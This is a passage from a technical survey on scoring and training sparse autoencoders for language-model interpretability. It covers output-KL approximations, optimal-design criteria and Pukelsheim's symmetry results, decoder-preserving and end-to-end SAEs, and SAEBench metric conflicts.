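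Even for behaviour, the weighting is an average over the text the auditor uses. Deshpande inserted his reconstructions into GPT-2 and found that, in all three pairs, the SAE trained to preserve readouts had 1–2.6% lower output KL on web text than its counterpart. But GPT-2 was 0.9–2.4 percentage points less accurate with that SAE than with its counterpart on prompts that test whether the model continues with the correct one of two names.

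The trace formula uses two approximations. The first replaces the separate $G(x)$ for each token with one average matrix. Suppose there are two equally common tokens and a single direction. The first token has sensitivity $G = 4$ and squared error $e^2 = 1$, and the second has $G = 0$ and $e^2 = 9$. The average of $\tfrac12 Ge^2$ is 1, but half the product of the two averages is 5. The formula overstates the damage because the dictionary's larger error falls where the model is insensitive. Training a dictionary on output KL rewards this placement of errors.

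The second approximation requires small errors. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that neither KL nor its quadratic approximation is an upper bound on the other in general. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two words. If both have probability ½ and the error shifts one logit by 10, the quadratic formula gives 12.5 and the true KL is 4.3. If one word has probability 0.01 and the error raises its logit by 5, the formula gives 0.12 and the true KL is 0.86. The formula is far too low in the second case because the error makes the rare word the more likely one.

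Real models also depart systematically from the quadratic form, under which doubling an error's length would quadruple the KL. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) scaled SAE errors to various lengths and recorded the KL. The curve typically began with a plateau, where the model's output barely changed, and then rose roughly linearly. For SAEs trained end to end (on the model's output as well as or instead of its activations), the KL stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. Such an SAE may look excellent at its actual error length but be close to the edge of the plateau.

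*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the shape of the plateau's edge. It rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the effect near the end of the model passed a threshold. It repeated this for mixtures of two directions. If the effect depends on a quadratic form, the threshold angles trace an ellipse in suitable coordinates, which has exponent 2. For directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", the exponent was about 2.3 across six models. Directions from an SAE's dictionary gave smaller exponents that were still above 2, while random directions gave about 2.

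An exponent above 2 means that the model is more sensitive to single concepts than to mixtures of them. No task weighting can reproduce this for more concepts than the activation has entries, because a quadratic form has at most one nonzero eigenvalue per dimension. But if the model is equally sensitive to two directions and the exponent is 2.3, an even mixture of them crosses the threshold only about 5% further out than it would under a quadratic form. The plateau is probably the larger source of error in the trace formula.

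The trace formula explains why errors of equal length can do unequal damage. Equal squared error means that $V$ has the same trace, but $\operatorname{tr}(GV)$ can still differ. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports Gurnee's finding that SAE reconstructions raised KL more than random vectors at the same distance from the activation. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the SAE errors were not unusually harmful compared with more realistic baselines. A random vector spreads its error evenly over all directions, including many to which the model may be insensitive.

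### When D and G agree, and why dictionaries are different

In experimental design, the D- and G-criteria lead to the same plan. *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960) describes a plan by the share of measurements at each input and allows any shares that add up to one. Let $M$ be the average of $f(x)f(x)^\top$ under those shares, let $k$ be the number of unknowns, and let $d(x)=f(x)^\top M^{-1}f(x)$, which is the variance of the prediction at $x$ up to a constant factor. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that a plan maximizes $\det M$ exactly when it minimizes the largest value of $d(x)$, and that this minimum is $k$.

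The proof starts from the average of $d(x)$ over the plan's own inputs. It equals $\operatorname{tr}(M^{-1}M)=k$, so the maximum can't be lower than $k$. Now move a small share $\alpha$ of the measurements to a single input $x$. The logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\det\left((1-\alpha)M+\alpha f(x)f(x)^\top\right)\Big|_{\alpha=0}=d(x)-k.$$

If the plan is D-optimal, no such move can raise the determinant, so $d(x)$ is at most $k$ everywhere and the plan is also G-optimal. Conversely, if the plan is G-optimal, the maximum of $d(x)$ is $k$, so no small move raises the determinant. Because the logarithm of the determinant is concave, no large move does either, and the plan is D-optimal. For a straight line on inputs from −1 to 1, the best plan under both criteria puts half the measurements at each end. Then $M$ is the identity and $d(x)=1+x^2$, with a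 maximum of 2.

The argument depends on moving an arbitrarily small share of the measurements, which requires a convex set of plans, meaning that any mixture of two plans is also a plan. Plans limited to whole numbers of measurements don't form such a set. With three measurements, for example, the inputs could be −1, 1 and 1, or −1, 0 and 1. The first plan has an information matrix with determinant 8 and a worst prediction variance of 1 (for $\sigma^2=1$). The second has determinant 6 and a worst variance of 0.83. The first plan is therefore better under D, and the second is better under G. Kiefer and Wolfowitz knew of this difference and note that the loss from rounding the ideal shares shrinks in proportion to the number of measurements.

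Even when the set of allowed plans is convex, the D-optimal and G-optimal plans can differ if the plan isn't free to move weight to any input. Sagnol and Harman consider three measurement directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, where the best plan gives each a third of the measurements. They then require the first share to exceed the second by at least 0.25, which keeps the set of allowed plans convex. Under this constraint, the D-optimal shares are 0.458, 0.208 and 0.333, while the G-optimal shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

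A short list of dictionaries has neither property. Among $P$, $Q$ and $R$, D selects $P$, while G, with the inputs 0, 1 and 2, selects $Q$. The list contains no slightly modified version of $P$ that would show how to improve it. The proof's starting point also fails, because a dictionary's information matrix is not an average of $ff^\top$ over the auditor's questions, so the worst error has no necessary relation to $k$.

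Mixing dictionaries doesn't restore the theorem. If an auditor uses $P$ on a random half of the tokens and $Q$ on the other half, the error matrices average, giving 0.8 and 2.75 on the diagonal and a determinant of 2.2, far worse than the 0.4 of $P$ alone. In an experiment, the information matrices would average instead, giving errors of about 0.19 and 2.18 and a determinant of 0.41.

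## Which assumptions make different criteria agree?

The criteria of the previous section often select different dictionaries, and an auditor may have no good reason to trust one criterion over another. Pukelsheim studied when the choice of criterion doesn't affect the ranking. His answer depends on symmetry, meaning which audits the auditor regards as interchangeable. The more audits are interchangeable, the fewer criteria remain, and the more pairs of dictionaries they all rank the same way. If no audits are interchangeable, every criterion remains, and they all agree only when one dictionary dominates the other. Under the strongest useful symmetry assumption, only the determinant remains, and it can rank any pair.

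### Criteria that respect domination

Pukelsheim calls a score $\phi$ an information functional if it meets the three conditions given earlier: it is nonnegative, it doubles when the information matrix doubles (and scales in the same way for any other positive factor), and it is concave. The last two conditions imply that, for any information matrices $C$ and $D$,

$$\phi(C+D)=2\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac12 C+\tfrac12 D\right)\ge\phi(C)+\phi(D).$$

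Now suppose $C\succeq D$. Then $C-D$ is positive semidefinite, so its score is nonnegative, and

$$\phi(C)=\phi\big((C-D)+D\big)\ge\phi(C-D)+\phi(D)\ge\phi(D).$$

This is why, as noted earlier, no information functional gives a dominated dictionary the higher score.

The converse needs only a small family of criteria. Pukelsheim (1987), in *Majorization orderings for linear regression designs*, uses the scores $z^\top Cz$, one for each nonzero vector $z$. These are information functionals because they are linear in $C$ and never negative. If $C$ scores at least as high as $D$ for every $z$, then $C-D$ is positive semidefinite by definition. A matrix is therefore the largest on a list in the Loewner order exactly when it is optimal for every information functional. An auditor who won't rule out any criterion can rank two matrices only when the Loewner order ranks them, which leaves many pairs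 unranked.

### What a symmetry adds

A symmetry is a group of transformations that, in the auditor's opinion, should not affect the score. A transformation $Q$ turns the information matrix $C$ into $QCQ^\top$, and a criterion is invariant if $\phi(QCQ^\top)=\phi(C)$ for every $Q$ in the group. Suppose that $C$ dominates some weighted average of transformed copies of $D$. Then, for every invariant information functional,

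$$\phi(C)\ \ge\ \phi\Big(\sum_i\alpha_iQ_iDQ_i^\top\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\alpha_i\,\phi(Q_iDQ_i^\top)\ =\ \phi(D),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are nonnegative and add up to one. The first step uses the Loewner order, the second uses concavity, and the third uses invariance.

Take two dictionaries with the information matrices

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

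The difference $C-D$ has eigenvalues 2.1 and −1.5, so neither dictionary dominates the other. But rotating $D$ by a quarter turn swaps its axes and gives a matrix with 2.5 and 0.9 on its diagonal, which $C$ dominates. Every rotation-invariant information functional therefore ranks $C$ above $D$.

| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| T (mean eigenvalue) | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| D (geometric mean) | 1.73 | 1.50 |
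| A (harmonic mean) | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| E (smallest eigenvalue) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Error, first direction | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| Error, second direction | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The criteria in the top four rows agree only because none of them can give one direction more weight than another. The second dictionary is still the better choice for auditing the second direction, where its error is less than half as large. Under a task weighting, it is better on average once the second direction has more than about 56% of the weight.

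### Three symmetries, from weak to strong

The weakest of the three assumptions is that the coordinate axes are interchangeable. This is reasonable when an experimenter compares fertilizers, for example, because their numbering is arbitrary. Kiefer called a design universally optimal if it is best under every criterion in a certain class. *Circular designs for total effects under interference models* (2022) lists his conditions for the class. Each criterion must be concave, unaffected by permutations, and never lower when the information matrix is multiplied by a larger number. Pukelsheim proves that, for comparing fertilizers with one another, a design that gives each fertilizer the same share of every plot of land is best under all permutation-invariant information functionals.

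Kiefer also found a simple test for universal optimality, which *On optimality of designs with three distinct eigenvalues* (2012) restates. A design passes if its information matrix has equal diagonal entries, equal off-diagonal entries and the largest trace available. The test works for treatment comparisons because their information matrices always have a zero eigenvalue, and the equal entries make all the other eigenvalues the same. A dictionary's matrix isn't guaranteed to have a zero eigenvalue. With the same pattern of equal entries, it has one eigenvalue for the all-ones direction and another for every perpendicular direction, and an auditor has to compare both.

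A stronger assumption than relabelling is that no rotation changes the score. A criterion can then depend only on the eigenvalues, which rules out some criteria that relabelling allows, such as the smallest diagonal entry. For the 2×2 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, this score is 2. Rotating the matrix by 45 degrees gives diagonal entries of 3 and 1, so the score drops to 1.

Under free rotation, an order called weak majorization determines when all the remaining criteria agree. An information matrix $C$ is at least as informative as $D$ in this order if, for every $k$, the sum of its $k$ smallest eigenvalues is at least as large as the same sum for $D$. Giovagnoli, Pukelsheim and Wynn (1987), in *Group invariant orderings and experimental designs*, explain that this order is necessary and sufficient for agreement. It is necessary because each of these sums is a rotation-invariant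 information functional. The sum for $k = 1$ is the E-score, and the sum of all the eigenvalues is the T-score times the number of dimensions. In two dimensions these are the only sums, so if E and T agree on a pair, every rotation-invariant information functional agrees with them.

The strongest symmetry also allows stretching, provided that volume stays the same. An auditor may then double one coordinate and halve another. With a suitable map of this kind, any positive definite $C$ becomes a multiple of the identity matrix. For the first dictionary above, the entries 3 and 1 both become $\sqrt3$. In $k$ dimensions, an invariant information functional must therefore satisfy

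$$\phi(C)=\phi\big((\det C)^{1/k}I\big)=(\det C)^{1/k}\,\phi(I).$$

Since $\phi(I)$ is a constant, every remaining criterion is a multiple of the D-score. Allowing all invertible maps would leave no criterion, because enlarging every coordinate by the same factor would have to both change the score and leave it unchanged.

| Interchangeable | Criteria that remain | When they all agree |
|---|---|---|
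| Nothing | All information functionals | One matrix dominates |
| Coordinate axes | Those that ignore the labels of the axes | No complete test known in 1987 |
| All directions | Functions of the eigenvalues | Weak majorization |
| All coordinates with the same volume | The determinant | Always |

### P, Q and R under free rotation

The dictionaries $P$, $Q$ and $R$ stay incomparable even when all directions are alike. The eigenvalues of their information matrices are 0.25 and 10 for $P$, 0.67 twice for $Q$, and 0.5 and 2 for $R$. The smallest eigenvalue ranks them $Q$, $R$, $P$ from best to worst. The sum of the eigenvalues ranks them $P$, $R$, $Q$, so the two criteria disagree on every pair.

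Comparing the error matrices gives a different answer. The criteria are now losses that are convex and increasing in $V$, and the test adds up the largest errors instead of the smallest amounts of information. The largest error and the total error are 4 and 4.1 for $P$, 1.5 and 3 for $Q$, and 2 and 2.5 for $R$. $P$ is now worse than both $Q$ and $R$, which remain incomparable. Giovagnoli and colleagues note that a ranking of information matrices always holds for the error matrices too, but the converse can fail. It fails here because convexity in $V$ excludes T and D, the two rotation-invariant criteria that rank $P$ first.

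Giovagnoli and colleagues favour information matrices, partly because they behave better when an experimenter cares about only some of the parameters. For dictionaries, there is a good argument for using error matrices, because an auditor who mixes two dictionaries averages their error matrices. An auditor who accepts this argument and has no preference among directions can reject $P$ without choosing between A and E.

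### Do activations have these symmetries?

Whether a symmetry applies is a practical question. In Pukelsheim's example, the formulas are the same whether an experiment varies position or time. Exchanging the left and right ends may be harmless, but exchanging yesterday and tomorrow is absurd.

The axes of a real activation don't look interchangeable. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the four largest entries of the hidden vectors to zero in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random entries left it at 63.7%. In Pythia 160M, an open language model, zeroing the six largest entries cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, and zeroing six random ones left it at 40.6%. The comparison is a little unfair, because zeroing a huge entry introduces a much larger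 error than zeroing an ordinary one. But the large entries also stay at fixed positions and hardly depend on the input, and Sun and colleagues found that replacing them with their average values does almost no harm. They work like constants that the model needs, so they probably carry little information about any particular prompt.

Rotation is harder to judge because transformers have a rotational symmetry in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes how to rotate this vector without changing the model's function. The same rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, from the embeddings to the output map.

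This symmetry does not make all audits alike. It rotates the model's frozen readouts together with the activations, so each readout's output stays the same. A rotation-invariant criterion needs the much stronger assumption that the score stays the same when the errors rotate but the readouts don't. That assumption is clearly wrong for a frozen network. In the three language models that Xiao and Wilson studied, the output map stretches its most amplified direction 14, 23 and 79 times as much as its least amplified one. An error in the most amplified direction therefore produces roughly 200 to 6,300 times as much squared error in the logits as an equal error in the least amplified one.

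Refitted readouts seem more promising because Deshpande proved that rotating the activations causes no readout distortion. But his distortion matrix compares labellings of tokens, so rotating that matrix freely would make all labellings interchangeable, which has the same drawback as the identity weighting.

The assumption is even less plausible in safety audits. A direction that indicates a request for help with a cyberattack matters more than one that indicates a sports article, even if both have the same variance and the model reads both equally strongly. Weights under which a small improvement on the second makes up for a large error on the first are wrong, and the right weights can't be determined from the geometry of the activations.

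### The case for the determinant, and against it

The best argument for the determinant is that the coordinates of a representation can be arbitrary. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) considers a network in which one part applies an invertible linear map to a hidden vector and the next part undoes it. The map changes lengths and angles in the hidden space but leaves the network's outputs the same. This change can alter a ranking by trace or largest eigenvalue, but not a ranking by determinant.

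*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that this freedom depends on where in the model one looks. In attention, the model computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and uses only their inner product. Applying an invertible map to the queries therefore has no effect if the keys undergo the matching inverse map, so lengths measured on keys alone depend on an arbitrary choice of parameters. Rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode word order, restrict the allowed maps but generally still permit unequal stretching. These changes to queries and keys leave the residual stream unchanged, so they give no reason to disregard lengths and angles there. That weakens the argument as it applies to the many SAEs, including Deshpande's, that work on the residual stream.

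Every information functional has a polar, which scores a matrix $C$ by the smallest value of $\operatorname{tr}(WC)$ over weightings $W$ that the original functional scores as one. T and E are polar to each other, up to a constant, and Pukelsheim also notes that D is the only generalized mean that is its own polar. Polarity is useful in proofs, but Pukelsheim concedes that polars have little statistical meaning in general, and an auditor gains nothing directly from them.

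The determinant also solves only part of the units problem. It makes the comparison of finished dictionaries independent of units, but the dictionaries still depend on the units used in training. Yao and colleagues note that an SAE's squared-error loss is unchanged only by maps that preserve length, so stretching the activations before training generally leads to a different dictionary.

A more serious objection is that small improvements in many directions can offset a very large error in one direction when dictionaries are ranked by determinant, and that direction may be the one an auditor needs. Suppose two dictionaries for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, have error matrices with the same eigenvectors. If one dictionary's error is 1% smaller in each of 767 directions, its error in the remaining direction can be about 2,200 times larger and the determinants will still be equal.

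An auditor who knows how the model uses a representation can avoid arbitrary units without accepting this trade. For example, an error $e$ in a key changes the key's inner product with a query $q$ by $q\cdot e$. If queries and errors are independent, the average squared change is $\operatorname{tr}(WV)$, with $W=\mathbb{E}[qq^\top]$. This is an L-score with the queries as its probes, so it doesn't depend on the choice of units. Errors still count more in directions where queries are large.

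## What survives compression when a dictionary is trained on a different score?

A score can rank finished dictionaries, but a designer can also train a dictionary to do well on it, and the choice of score then affects what the dictionary keeps. Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAE, from July 2026, is a useful case because its training objective includes readout distortion, which measures how far the predictions of refitted probes move. (The "decoder" in the name is the refitted probe, not the SAE's own decoder.)

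### What a rank limit would keep

Deshpande's Theorem 3 replaces sparsity with a simpler restriction. The stand-in may use only $r$ directions, the same ones for every token. Under squared error, principal component analysis (PCA) gives the best such stand-in by keeping the directions along which the activations vary most.

Let $s$ be the variance along a direction, here meaning the sum of the squared components of the $n$ activations along it. Dropping the direction adds $s$ to the total squared error. If all targets count equally, it adds

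$$\left(\frac{s}{s+n\lambda}\right)^2$$

to the readout distortion. To see why, take the activations' own components along the direction as the target. A ridge probe on the original activations predicts the fraction $s/(s+n\lambda)$ of each value, while a probe on the stand-in predicts zero. The fraction never reaches one, so the cost levels off. With $n\lambda=1$:

| Variance of the dropped direction | Added squared error | Added readout distortion |
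|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |

Under both scores, the loss from dropping a direction rises with its variance, so the best stand-in keeps the same directions in the same order. The proof relies on the fact that a stand-in with $r$ directions has a prediction operator of rank at most $r$. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest such operator to the original keeps its $r$ largest eigenvalues, and the PCA stand-in has exactly that operator. So under a rank limit, a designer who treats all targets alike gains nothing by replacing squared error.

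Unequal targets can change the order. Corollary 4 covers task weightings that share their axes with the activations. Each direction then has a single weight $\omega$, and the loss from dropping it is $\omega\,(s/(s+n\lambda))^2$. Suppose the stand-in can keep only one of two directions, with variances 9 and 1, and $n\lambda=1$. The losses from dropping them are $0.81\,\omega_1$ and $0.25\,\omega_2$, so the best stand-in keeps the lower-variance direction only if its weight is more than $0.81/0.25=3.24$ times the other's.

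That threshold depends heavily on the ridge penalty. For these two variances it is

$$\left(\frac{9\,(1+n\lambda)}{9+n\lambda}\right)^2 ,$$

which approaches 1 for a tiny penalty and 81 for a huge one. At $n\lambda=3$ it equals 9, the ratio of the variances, which is also the threshold under a squared error with the same weights. A designer who sets the penalty is therefore also deciding how much variance counts.

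### The training objective

An SAE can use different directions for different tokens, so the rank argument is only a guide to what it will keep. To train one on readout distortion, Deshpande splits each batch into groups of tokens. For each group $g$, he computes the prediction operators $K_g$ and $\hat{K}_g$ of the activations and the reconstructions, and applies both to a matrix $Y_g$ whose columns are random targets. The distortion term is

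$$R=\frac{\sum_g\|(K_g-\hat{K}_g)Y_g\|_F^2}{\sum_g\|K_gY_g\|_F^2}.$$

The score is 0 if the probes' predictions don't change and 1 if the reconstruction is all zeros. Because the probes' targets are random, nobody has to label the tokens. The targets have no preferred direction, so on average they weight all labellings of the tokens equally.

The objective combines $R$ with the ordinary squared error, because $R$ alone would accept any rotation of the activations.

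Deshpande tried seven weights for the distortion term, from 0.03125 to 1, in short runs of 25 million tokens. His rule was to take the smallest weight that reduced distortion by at least 10% while raising squared error by at most 1%, which was 0.03125. The extra term makes each training step about 21% longer, not counting the time needed to run the language model.

### Tests on artificial data

With artificial data, the tasks that should matter can be chosen in advance. Deshpande generated sparse data, built a task weighting around a family of tasks to protect, and tested the SAEs on new combinations of those tasks. Across ten random seeds, the SAE trained with the task weighting had 25.3% less error on the protected tasks than the one trained on squared error alone.

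The strength of the weighting hardly mattered. Deshpande varied it from a quarter of the theoretical crossover to four times that value, and the median reduction stayed between 23.9% and 26.6%. The rank theory predicts a switch in that range, but none appeared, so a designer can't use a calculation like the one that gave 3.24 to work out how much weight a sparse dictionary needs.

With equal weights on all targets, both objectives would have led to the same directions under a rank limit. Sparse dictionaries also departed from the theory in this case. The median reduction in distortion was 15.5%, while squared error rose by 12.4%.

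### Three pairs of dictionaries for GPT-2

For the main experiment, Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 16,384 directions and averaged 32 active features per token. The two SAEs in a pair started from the same random weights and trained on the same 100 million tokens in the same order, so only the objective differed. The table compares the decoder-preserving SAE with the standard one in each pair.

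| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout distortion | −10.6% | −11.4% | −10.8% |
| Squared error | −0.3% | −0.3% | −0.1% |
| Output KL on web text | −1.0% | −2.6% | −2.2% |
| Accuracy at choosing the right name (percentage points) | −2.39 | −0.88 | −1.51 |

The main result is in the first two rows, where the decoder-preserving SAEs had about 11% less distortion on new text with no loss of reconstruction quality. Training on squared error had therefore left room to improve readout quality without worsening reconstruction. At a weight of 0.25, distortion fell further, by about 24%, but squared error rose by about 7%.

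The decoder-preserving SAEs still had lower distortion when Deshpande halved or doubled the size of the token groups, shuffled tokens between groups, or recalibrated the ridge penalty.

A fixed reweighting of the squared error, which the rank theory suggests, might achieve the same thing more simply, with no probes to compute during training. Deshpande tried this, but none of his versions reached the reconstruction error he needed for a fair comparison, so the question is open. Whitening the errors instead made distortion about 12% worse.

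More training might also close the gap. When Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs for a six-label readout of a small Qwen model, removing the readout's stretching raised the explained variance of the reconstructed logits by 0.0198 after 60 passes through the data, but by only 0.0016 after 1,000. Deshpande's gap shows no sign of closing so far, since the chosen weight gave a reduction of at least 10% after 25 million tokens and about 11% after 100 million.

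### Which targets gained and which lost

An average reduction of 11% is compatible with large losses on some targets, so Deshpande also compared the SAEs target by target. For each of 128 groups of tokens, he drew 4,096 random targets and counted a difference as material if it exceeded 5% of the group's average distortion. Depending on the pair, the decoder-preserving SAE was materially better on 67.0–69.4% of the targets, the standard one on 8.7–10.0%, and neither on the rest. No difference matrix was positive semidefinite.

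Random targets are a poor way to find the worst loss. In 128 dimensions, a random target spreads its weight over all the eigenvectors of the difference matrix, so the advantage on it is usually close to the average. In an invented example, switching to a new SAE gains 1 unit on each of 127 perpendicular targets and loses 20 on the remaining one. The old SAE would do better on only about 1% of random targets, but an auditor who needed the remaining target would lose 20 units by switching. The smallest eigenvalue of the difference matrix gives this loss directly.

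The targets on which the decoder-preserving SAE did better also changed from one training run to the next. It was materially better on about 32.7% of the random targets in all three pairs, close to the 31.8% expected if the pairs were independent. An auditor therefore can't infer from one pair which targets will do worse in another. However, these targets are arbitrary labellings of 128 tokens, and concepts that people can name might behave more consistently.

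### What the gain did not buy

The distortion term does nothing to preserve the frozen model's behaviour. Deshpande had decided in advance to allow output KL on web text to rise by up to 1%. As the table shows, it improved slightly instead, but accuracy at choosing the right name fell.

In the name test, called indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". GPT-2 without an SAE chose the right name on 99.66% of 2,048 prompts.

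The gain in readouts did not produce cleaner features either. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, another small language model, Deshpande fitted probes for 113 labelled tasks, limiting each probe to five features. He measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The decoder-preserving SAE's AUROC was 0.0039 lower on average across 60 families of related tasks, although it was higher in 29 of them. Probes that used the full code or the full reconstruction performed almost identically on the two SAEs. So for the concepts in this benchmark, lower distortion over arbitrary labellings made no visible difference to probe performance.

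Xiao and Wilson saw a similar gap between reconstruction and detection. They chose one feature per class to recognize a text's emotion, topic or sentiment. On the two language models held out for testing, removing the stretching raised AUROC by more than 0.01 in two settings, lowered it by more than 0.01 in two others, and changed it less in the remaining eight. In all 18 settings, a single coordinate chosen from the activations after a change of axes, without an SAE, beat the average result from the SAEs trained without stretching.

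Deshpande's main evidence comes from one layer of one small model. It proves that two SAEs with the same sparsity and almost the same squared error can differ by a tenth in readout distortion, but it isn't enough to predict the difference for a large model. The confidence intervals don't help with this because they reflect variation in the test text rather than in training. Readout distortion also fell by over 10% in a single pair of SAEs on an earlier GPT-2 layer and by 9.1% in a single pair on Pythia-160M. An attempt with JumpReLU SAEs gave no usable comparison because they missed their sparsity target and about half of their features never became active.

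### Training on the model's output

Other designers have tried to protect the model's behaviour directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the reconstruction into the frozen model and train the SAE with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)+\phi\,\|z\|_1 ,$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. No term compares the reconstruction with the activation, so an error costs nothing if the prediction stays the same. For small errors, this is close to training on the score $\operatorname{tr}(GV)$ from the discussion of output KL.

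On GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs raised cross-entropy less than 45% as much as standard SAEs with the same number of active features. When both raised cross-entropy by about 0.145, the end-to-end SAE used 28 active features per token, compared with 69 for the standard SAE.

With the end-to-end SAE, activations in every later layer were much further from their original values, even though the final predictions were similar. Two end-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different features, while standard SAEs learned similar ones. Many dictionaries can apparently produce the same output through different internal computations, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know which computation the original model uses.

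Braun and colleagues reduced the problem by adding the squared error at all later layers, but not at the SAE's own layer, to the training loss. This SAE needed 37 active features for a slightly smaller rise in cross-entropy. Its errors in the late layers were close to those of the standard SAE, and its features were again similar across seeds. The SAE still dropped some information, including a direction that the standard SAE reproduced faithfully but that had little effect on the model's output.

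In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on squared error and added output KL only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical run. This removed 20–50% of the rise in cross-entropy and usually matched full end-to-end training. Even a rank-two correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of the damage to the model's predictions probably has a simple cause that squared error underweights.

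Karvonen also compared this mixture with a final stage that used KL alone. The model predicted text equally well in both cases, but the squared error was much worse with KL alone. Keeping the squared-error term therefore preserved parts of the activation that training on KL alone lost.

### What output training can miss

An auditor may want information that the model represents but isn't currently using. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, looked for such information in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained some SAEs on squared error and others on output KL, using the same web text, and searched them for features that revealed facts about the user, such as marital status. For each fact, they took the single feature that best separated two possible values and recorded its accuracy.

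With little training data, the KL-trained SAEs did well even with few active features. As the data grew, they covered user facts less well, and their features stopped becoming more interpretable at around 72 million tokens. SAEs trained on squared error with 50 active features kept improving and overtook them. Huang and colleagues suspect that output KL is too easy to reduce and so stops providing a useful training signal. The SAEs may also have gradually discarded facts that rarely affect the next token, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

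A designer can also discard directions before training begins. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B to its last layer over many prompts. They kept the 1,536 of 2,304 directions with the largest average effect and trained SAEs on those alone. This amounts to a task weighting of 1 for the "live" directions they kept and 0 for the "quiet" ones they dropped.

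Probes restricted to a few features did about as well on these SAEs as on SAEs of the same design trained on the full activations, and slightly better in one setting. The model itself did worse, with loss recovered falling from 97–99% to 89–94%. Most of the drop came from removing the quiet directions, since removing them without using an SAE already reduced loss recovered to 92–95%. Restoring them brought it back to 99%. Loss recovered overstates how well any replacement for the activations works, so these differences are larger than they appear.

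The model needs directions that were chosen for their small effect on it, probably because the effects can cancel in the average. If moving along a direction raises a later activation by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero but the average squared effect is 1. Output KL depends on squared effects, so such a direction can be quiet by this test and still matter in every context. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues themselves warn that a quiet direction may matter in particular contexts. A designer who wants to weight errors by their effect on the model should therefore square the effects before averaging them.

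## Do benchmark scores rank real dictionaries the same way?

Deshpande compared pairs of dictionaries that differed in only one training choice and found that some scores improved while others got worse. Larger comparisons show similar conflicts across many kinds of SAE. Part of the conflict is real, but part comes from scores that are too noisy to separate similar dictionaries or that can rank a worse dictionary above a better one.

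### Eight metrics and seven designs

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M and scored them on eight metrics. The SAEs came in seven designs and three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features), with 20 to 1,000 active features per token.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the reconstruction inserted |
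| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict, from a description of a feature, which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a probe limited to a few features detects a named concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over part of its job |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there |
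| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features cures a biased probe, such as one that relies on gender to detect a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a few features damages the probe for one class but not the probes for related classes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject but leaves other knowledge intact |

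The clearest reversal involves Matryoshka SAEs, whose features are arranged in nested groups, from a small one up to the full dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the features in the smallest groups to represent general concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 to 200 active features, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But they recovered less of the model's loss than TopK SAEs or their BatchTopK variant, which keeps the largest code entries across a whole batch of tokens.

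The rankings of other designs also changed between metrics. The original design, which uses an $L_1$ penalty, was worst on loss recovered. But with 65,000 features and more than 200 of them active, it was best when a probe could use only one feature. Results also depended on the model. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

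The best number of active features depended on the metric. Features were often easier to describe when few were active. Reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL and TPP scores improved with more active features, and RAVEL and TPP were best above 400, far outside the usual range. Sparse probing and SCR were sometimes best at intermediate numbers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active features as a compromise.

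Larger dictionaries generally scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability. Absorption got worse with size for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR fell with size for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. The proposed explanation is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one general concept among several narrow features, so no small group of them captures it. But all the SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest ones may also have needed more training.

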